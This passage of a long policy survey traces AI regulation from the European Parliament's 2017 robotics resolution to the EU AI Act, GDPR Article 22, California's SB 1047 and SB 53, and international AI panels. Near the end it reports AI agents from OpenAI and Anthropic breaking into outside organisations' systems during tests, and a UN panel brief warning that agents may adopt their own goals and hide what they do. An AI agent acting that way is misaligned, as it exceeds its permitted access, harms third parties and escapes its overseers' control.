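These articles are broader than the 2017 proposal because they cover hiring software and credit scoring as well as some machines, but they don't require a log for robots that are not high-risk. Nor do they require a record of a system's internal reasoning, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* considered crucial. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that a log of inputs and outputs may also miss confusion between people and AI about who is responsible for what, which causes many failures.

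The purpose of an investigation has also changed. Winfield and colleagues wanted to copy aviation, where investigators look for lessons and do not assign blame, so that people speak openly. Under Article 73, the company investigates itself and reports to an authority that can punish it. This gives the public a stronger guarantee of action, but also gives the company a reason to write a cautious report.

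Logging and incident reporting count as transformed. For most high-risk systems, the logging duty will not apply until December 2027. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the law that postponed the duty a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". There is little evidence that these requirements came from Winfield and Jirotka's paper. The European Parliament had already asked for a "black box" in advanced robots in February 2017, five months before Winfield and Jirotka presented the paper.

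### The right to contest an automated decision

The right to challenge a computer's decision is the oldest of these ideas. France limited automated decisions in a 1978 data law, and a 1995 European directive extended similar protection to the rest of the union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in 2018. Its Article 22, which is based on the directive's rule, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

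Such decisions are allowed only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a decision relies on contract or consent, the person may still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended, but courts have made this harder. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the case of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

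Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. Otherwise each company could have said the other was responsible, leaving the applicant with nobody to challenge.

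To contest a decision, a person also needs to know the reasons for it. In 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring company wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

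The right to contest automated decisions counts as adopted, and the rulings have made it stronger than its wording suggested. It still helps only people who know that a decision about them was automated and are willing to complain, and few would go to court over €10 a month. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in a 2025 law. It now allows most fully automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they use sensitive data such as health records.

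### Frontier developers write their own rules

American states have also preferred disclosure to control, but only after trying stricter rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state sue them if they neglected their duties and harm followed.

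Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it focused on the largest models regardless of their use, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Many technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistle-blowers. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, revised his next bill, SB 53, in line with these recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan all left out the earlier bill's liability for developers.

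| Law | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework and risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistle-blowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Similar disclosure, incident reports within 72 hours |
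| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Independent audits of safety practices |

New York's legislature originally wanted to bar the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the result closely follows California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three states' laws appear to be a deliberate set. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also compares them in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026).

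SB 53 clearly descends from SB 1047, since both have the same author and SB 53 drew on a report that followed the veto of SB 1047. But under SB 1047 California would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care, while SB 53 requires the developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. These laws cover disasters, which SB 53 defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. They do not cover ordinary harms, such as an unfair refusal of a loan.

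SB 53 requires a developer to publish any significant change to its rules, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it does not forbid weakening them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The main limit of disclosure as a form of oversight is that it can hold a company to its rules only until the company changes them.

The law has still given outsiders something to check. Also in February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that the company's published framework required for a model with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI disputed the group's reading. The state's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, whereas before 2026 the company would only have been accused of breaking a promise.

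One accusation does not show that SB 53 makes developers more careful, and most of the companies it covers were publishing safety frameworks before it passed. Illinois's audits could provide better evidence, because auditors can examine internal records that watchdog groups never see. Dunne notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. Illinois has in effect adopted one of the duties in a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed.

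## From the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the source of many of Europe's duties to disclose, assess and keep records, grew partly out of a debate about robots. According to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and civil law in 2015, and the group delivered a draft in May 2016. On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament passed a resolution developed from that draft.

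Official records give different counts for the vote, though both show a large majority. Parliament's press release and Insurance Journal (2017) give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in Parliament's database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. It has to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, which may refuse but must give reasons (European Parliament press release, 2017).

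### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague in its first paragraph, but most of its requests were practical. Its definition of a smart robot included adapting to its surroundings and having "at least a minor physical support". This covered driverless cars and care robots but not a program that scored loan applications.

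Parliament wanted the Commission to consider an EU agency whose experts would advise public bodies, monitor the use of robots and recommend rules. It also wanted a register of at least some categories of advanced robots, and a voluntary charter with a code of conduct for engineers and model "licences" for designers and users. The designer's licence was a list of instructions, such as to build in "kill switches" and to make robots recognisable as robots. Nobody would issue or revoke these licences, unlike the permits in Tutt's scheme.

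Parliament asked the Commission to study two approaches to liability, without choosing between them. If a warehouse robot crushed a worker's foot, strict liability would require the worker to prove only the injury and that the robot's harmful functioning had caused it. Under what Parliament called a risk management approach, the worker would claim from whoever could have reduced the danger, perhaps a warehouse owner who had left out a safety barrier. Parliament wanted compulsory insurance under either approach, along with a fund for victims of uninsured robots.

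The European Parliament rejected a tax on robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, had argued that robots create jobs by raising productivity. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who wrote the report, told EU Reporter (2017) that right-wing parties had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

| Request in 2017 | What exists in December 2026 | Verdict |
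|---|---|---|
| An EU agency for robotics and AI | The AI Office, a part of the Commission with powers to investigate and punish | Transformed |
| A register of advanced robots | A database of high-risk AI systems, which companies must use once the high-risk rules apply | Transformed |
| A code of conduct and model licences | Ethics guidelines for AI, but no official licences | Code transformed, licences abandoned |
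| New liability rules | A revised law on defective products that covers software | Transformed |
| Compulsory insurance and a fund | No general scheme for robots or AI | Abandoned |
| Possible "electronic person" status | Nothing | Abandoned |

### Should a robot be a legal person?

Electronic personhood was the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to examine, and it was meant only for the most sophisticated robots "in the long run". Parliament worried that nobody would be legally responsible for a robot that learned from experience. For example, one company might build a care robot, another might write its software and a nursing home might train it. If the robot then broke a patient's arm, a court might find that none of them could have foreseen the accident.

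The law already treats companies as persons so they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. A robot with the same status could have its own fund, and an injured patient could claim from it without proving who was to blame. Each robot would carry a registration number so that anyone it hurt could look up the fund and its limits.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the proposed legal status for robots. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational news reports. They also argued that existing legal models did not suit robots. A robot with the status of a human being might have a claim to dignity, pay or citizenship. Companies were a poor model because people direct them, while the robots in question were supposed to act by themselves. A trust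 would need a human trustee to manage the robot.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, suspected that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility. The resolution gave some grounds for this suspicion, since it suggested that companies paying into a fund might get limited liability in return. If a manufacturer had put €1 million into a robot's fund and the robot caused €3 million of injuries, the victims might have been unable to claim the other €2 million from anyone.

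Supporters could reply that limited liability also protects the shareholders of ordinary companies and encourages useful investment. But solving the problem Parliament had identified did not require personhood. In the same resolution, Parliament had proposed compulsory insurance for robots, and insurers already pay the victims of car accidents without anyone treating the car as a person.

In 2019 a group of liability experts advised the Commission that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because people and organisations could answer for harm the systems caused. Parliament changed its mind in October 2020, when it stated in a new resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

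### Who pays when AI causes harm

In that 2020 resolution, Parliament also drafted a liability law. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to buy insurance. The Commission's milder AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, kept the usual rule that victims must prove fault but made this easier to do.

A rejected job applicant, for example, could have asked a court to order the company to hand over evidence about a high-risk hiring tool. If it refused, the court could have presumed that the company had breached its duties. If the applicant established a breach that had probably affected the result, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise.

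In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Axel Voss, the German conservative handling the directive in Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake. Industry groups had argued that the directive was unnecessary because the EU had just revised its law on defective products.

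The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which courts could disagree about whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they took care. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult for the victim.

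This law would help the patient with the broken arm because it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination, or lost earnings without one of these kinds of damage, so the job applicant would have to use national discrimination law. The withdrawn directive would have helped the applicant prove the case.

Manufacturers can also still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Parliament originally worried about robots that behave in ways nobody could foresee, so the revised law has solved only part of the problem.

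### From robots to risk

EU officials shifted their main focus from robots to AI. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and campaign groups. The group's ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He later wrote that industry representatives had got the phrase "red lines" removed, and he accused the Commission of "ethics washing". His complaint about the guidelines was fair, but the group recommended banning mass scoring in separate advice two months later. The AI Act now bans social scoring and cites the group's guidelines in its preamble, so the guidelines,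 like the OECD principles, influenced binding law.

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to risk. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector and its use were dangerous. A hospital's appointment software, for instance, would not usually count, because only the sector is risky. The Commission made an exception for recruitment, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector.

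The Commission presented its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft covered software whether or not it was part of a robot. Its main mechanism came from EU product safety law, under which makers of toys, lifts and machines check their products and attach a CE mark. The Commission cited Parliament's resolutions of October 2020, which had cited the 2017 robotics resolution. These citations are documentary evidence that the Act descends from the 2017 resolution.

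The draft had a large gap because it regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. National governments started to add rules for such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Parliament added stricter ones in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. After more than 36 hours of talks that December, negotiators reached a compromise that kept the binding rules. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August.

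### The four levels

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, as Tutt had also wanted to do for dangerous algorithms.

| Level | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; detecting employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell the system for this use or use it in this way |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring and exam marking; AI safety parts in lifts or medical devices | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards |
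| Transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | Notices and labels, under Article 50 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters and most video games | No duties specific to the level |

A system can fall under two of the AI Act's risk levels. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also be identified as AI. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the higher figure applies to large companies. This is more than twice the maximum for breaking most other rules.

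Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes this involves a "notified body", an outside organisation authorised by a government to do the checks. AI in a medical device usually needs an outside assessment if the device itself does. For uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the maker normally does the assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that, among these uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

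### A hiring tool goes on sale

Suppose a Dutch company builds a program that learns from past hiring decisions and ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company first checks whether the program is high-risk under the Act. The Act lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, but exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. The ranking program does not qualify for this exemption because it profiles people.

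The company must then set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and check its training data for errors and bias. A program trained on the records of a firm that mostly hired men, for example, might learn to prefer men. The company must also write technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, complaints and software changes.

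The company's own staff then check the tool and the documents against the Act's requirements. If the staff are satisfied, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It can then start selling the tool without having shown it to any official or outside tester.

Employers who buy the tool must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell employees and applicants about its use. The company that sells the tool must keep monitoring how it performs and repeat the assessment after any substantial change the company makes to it. A national authority can demand the documents, order corrections or take the tool off the market.

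| | A licence for the hiring tool, as Tutt proposed | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it may go on sale | A public agency | The company |
| When officials see the evidence | Before the first sale | After the sale, if they ask |
| Standard for bias | A numerical limit, such as 20% under-representation | A duty to look for bias and reduce it, with no fixed limit |
| If the evidence is poor | No approval | The tool may be on sale until somebody notices |

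The European method is quicker and needs far fewer officials. It relies on companies to judge their own products honestly and on authorities to catch those that don't. New York's rule on bias audits shows how this can fail, because outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt. The EU has two advantages over New York: regulators can demand the technical file, and a company that uses the exemption must still register its tool.

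### General-purpose models and the AI Office

General-purpose models have separate rules. Every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions for some open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

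The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

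That is almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold.

Computing power is a convenient measure because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But better methods allow developers to build equally capable models with less computing, so any fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model is less risky than the presumption implies, and by letting the Commission add smaller models to the category. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*,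 2026).

The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order companies to correct problems. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to restrict a model and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU can take a model off its market, but this is not a licensing system because developers still do not need permission to release a model.

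The European AI Office does more than the agency Parliament proposed in 2017, which would have been mostly advisory, but it is less independent because it is part of the Commission. It is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

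Most leading developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office how it does so.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the bodies writing technical standards were late, so companies did not know exactly how to meet the requirements. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

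The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Parliament and the member states agreed on the details in May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those models; most transparency duties |
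| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual images; marking by older systems that generate content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

If the Dutch company starts selling its hiring tool before the delayed high-risk requirements take effect on 2 December 2027, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release tools early and then not change them, although software that nobody updates soon loses customers.

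The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not ensure that it reaches a particular level. Machinery will fall under its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so an AI feature that only makes a product more convenient will not count.

Other changes made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban also covers general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards and let people easily and repeatedly make such images.

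The AI Office now also supervises most AI systems whose makers developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it would oversee a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would oversee the same tool if the Dutch company built it on OpenAI's model.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Campaigners argue that lobbying weakened the Act, and they have good evidence that companies had privileged access. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI during most of 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. TIME revealed that OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

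It is harder to show how much the companies gained. Mistral, a French developer whose advisers included a former digital minister, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, as did France in November 2023. But the binding rules survived, and the final Act had more prohibitions than the Commission's first draft. Business had more success with the high-risk level, where negotiators added the exemption for narrow tasks. The original draft would have treated every listed system as high-risk.

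The delay is the clearest case of companies getting much of what they wanted. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They got 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products. The standards were late, so officials had their own reason to postpone the rules. Lobbying cannot explain everything in the Omnibus either, because the Commission had wanted to drop the registration of exempted systems, but the final text kept a simpler form of it.

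Business groups make the opposite complaint, that the Act burdens European firms. The EU partly conceded this in the Omnibus, which stated that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". But it attributed this to late standards and unprepared authorities, which are problems with carrying out the law more than with its requirements.

Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's price. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost much more, between €193,000 and €330,000. A large firm that already has one would pay little extra, but the full amount could ruin a start-up. The law therefore lets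 smaller firms use simplified procedures.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that this figure wrongly assumed that companies did not already have quality management systems. Their objection is convincing, but nobody can check either estimate yet, because no company has had to comply with the high-risk rules.

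For the same reason, the high-risk rules cannot have done much to cause Europe's weakness in AI, except by discouraging investors in advance. European companies were already far behind American ones in private AI investment when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Foreign companies must also obey the Act when they sell in Europe. A small European firm is still at a disadvantage because it probably makes most of its sales there and cannot spread the cost of complying over customers elsewhere.

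### The first investigations

The AI Office used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft, gave access to outside evaluators and monitored the use of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they followed copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

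In October the AI Office sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

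By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

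The investigations could fail because the Act exempts research and testing done before a product is on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if the companies had already released the models involved, because the systemic-risk duties would then apply.

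The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents ended up on other organisations' computers, though neither company intended to test them there. No court has yet decided whether this counts as real-world testing.

Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond information requests and, if necessary, use its full powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the AI Office to be able to verify what companies tell it, for example about the computing power they use. The strictest duties in the Act still depend largely on developers' own accounts of their models.

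## International institutions for AI

The EU can question American AI companies because they sell in Europe, but its rules do not cover a model that a company keeps out of the European market. Three proposals from 2017 and 2018 would have created international institutions for AI, modeled on those for particle physics, trade and banking rules, and climate science.

### A laboratory, an organisation and a panel

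In July 2017 The New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward*, by Gary Marcus, who later testified beside Sam Altman in the Senate. Marcus thought university laboratories were too small to teach a machine to read, because the job involved analysing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, and any one of these could occupy a laboratory for a lifetime. Companies had enough money but preferred narrow problems, such as where to place advertisements.

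In an essay that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus envied physicists for having CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars of funding. He suggested a similar international mission to teach machines to read, and wanted the results to be a public good. He did not say which countries would join or what they would pay. CERN's member states contribute according to their national income, and its founding convention prohibits military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

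Erdélyi, a lawyer, and Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO) in early 2018. Rajesh Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had called for a similar body a few weeks earlier. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a revised version of their paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith explained how much power the IAIO should have. They expected countries to need binding rules eventually, because each would be tempted to break a weaker agreement for its own advantage and the others would struggle to notice.

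"Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution" (2018) proposed that an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO) begin as an informal body in a neutral country and publish nonbinding recommendations and standards. The paper argued that governments did not yet know what to regulate and would be reluctant to share secrets or give up control over a technology with military uses. The IAIO might gain stronger powers later, as the informal trade arrangements of 1947 grew into the World Trade Organization.

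The third proposal came in June 2018, when Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research rather than doing its own. The mandate they announced that December, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, covered topics from scientific advances to geopolitics. France's digital minister expected G7 and EU countries to take part, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018).

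| | Marcus's laboratory | IAIO | Canadian-French panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Not stated | Governments, with companies and academics | G7 and EU countries, with scientists, companies and campaigners |
| What it would produce | Machines that can read | Recommendations, guidelines and standards | Reports and assessments that members asked for |
| What it could compel | Nothing | Nothing at first; perhaps enforcement later, if states agreed | Nothing |

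### Has anyone paid for a CERN for AI?

No group of governments has built a shared AI laboratory like CERN. The European Commission has come closest. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in 2024 to pool Europe's AI research as CERN does for physics, and in November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE with €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE connects researchers in existing institutions and helps them get computing power and data, but it has no central laboratory. The Commission also wants to raise €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. Von der Leyen has compared these to CERN, although companies would own part of them and use them for their own products.

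In 2017 Marcus complained that no machine could read as reliably as an eleven-year-old or summarise a story on request, and he thought companies were unlikely to change that. Commercial language models now do both easily. His other argument has held up better, because a few companies own the most capable models and decide who may use them. The proposal for a shared laboratory counts as stalled rather than abandoned, because the Commission is still officially pursuing a European version.

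### The panel becomes a partnership

Canada and France planned to launch their panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. The United States declined to join, fearing that the panel would slow innovation. That month, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), in the journal Nature, argued that the panel needed protection from undue influence.

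The United States joined the panel in May 2020, partly to counter China. The panel started work the next month as the Global Partnership on AI, with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. Its new aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. Its working groups produced reports and practical projects on subjects such as data and the future of work, but no regular assessment of the science like the IPCC's.

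The Global Partnership had grown to 29 members by July 2024, when it merged with the AI work of the OECD, which had hosted its secretariat from the start. The combined partnership began with 44 countries and kept the old name. It descends from the Canadian-French panel but counts as transformed because its main task changed from assessing research to helping governments use that research.

The OECD now also does much of what Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted from the IAIO. It brings governments together and publishes non-binding standards. In 2020 they had suggested that the OECD, UNESCO or the Global Partnership could take on the role, since a new institution would only compete with existing ones. Their organisation therefore also counts as transformed. They had hoped it would shape national laws before countries wrote conflicting ones, but the EU, China and several American states have since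 written their own. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which suggests that not every government regards the OECD as its forum.

### Two attempts at an IPCC for AI

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments asked for a report on the science of advanced AI, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, and does not recommend policies. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated advisers. The team published an interim version in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates between the full reports. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 report.

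The UN's panel has a broader subject and membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington says the panel came directly from a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. It therefore did not develop from the Canadian-French panel, though it resembles it. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may also write briefs on particular subjects. They may not cover military AI.

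The General Assembly set up the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States forced a vote on its membership. The members were approved 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations. The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. That objection fits a regulator better than this panel, which is a group of scientists who summarise research and has no authority over anyone's AI. She also complained that the selection process had not been transparent. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

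Bengio became co-chair of this panel as well, with the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July 2026 they released the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence to act, but "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late". The International AI Safety Report had called much the same problem the "evidence dilemma" in 2025.

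The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that losing control of an AI system requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three were present in the incident. The experts thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but said the uncertainty was not evidence that these systems would stay controllable.

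| | Global Partnership on AI | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Who takes part | 44 countries when it joined the OECD's work | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | AI policy and its practice | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of all non-military AI |
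| Results by late 2026 | Project reports and yearly meetings | One interim and two full reports, two updates | A preliminary report and a brief |

### Fast science or agreed science?

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, partly because governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. An AI panel that worked this way would describe models that companies had long since replaced. Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the UN panel works faster by giving governments less control, and that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

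Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, but richer countries refused. The final resolution did not explain how the panel should settle its rules or approve its reports. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

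Four people can hardly dictate the findings of 40, though they may know things about unreleased models that the others don't. The lack of government approval probably matters more. Once a government has accepted an IPCC summary line by line, it cannot easily dispute the science in later negotiations. No government has to accept the UN panel's findings in this way, which keeps officials from weakening the findings but leaves them free to ignore them.

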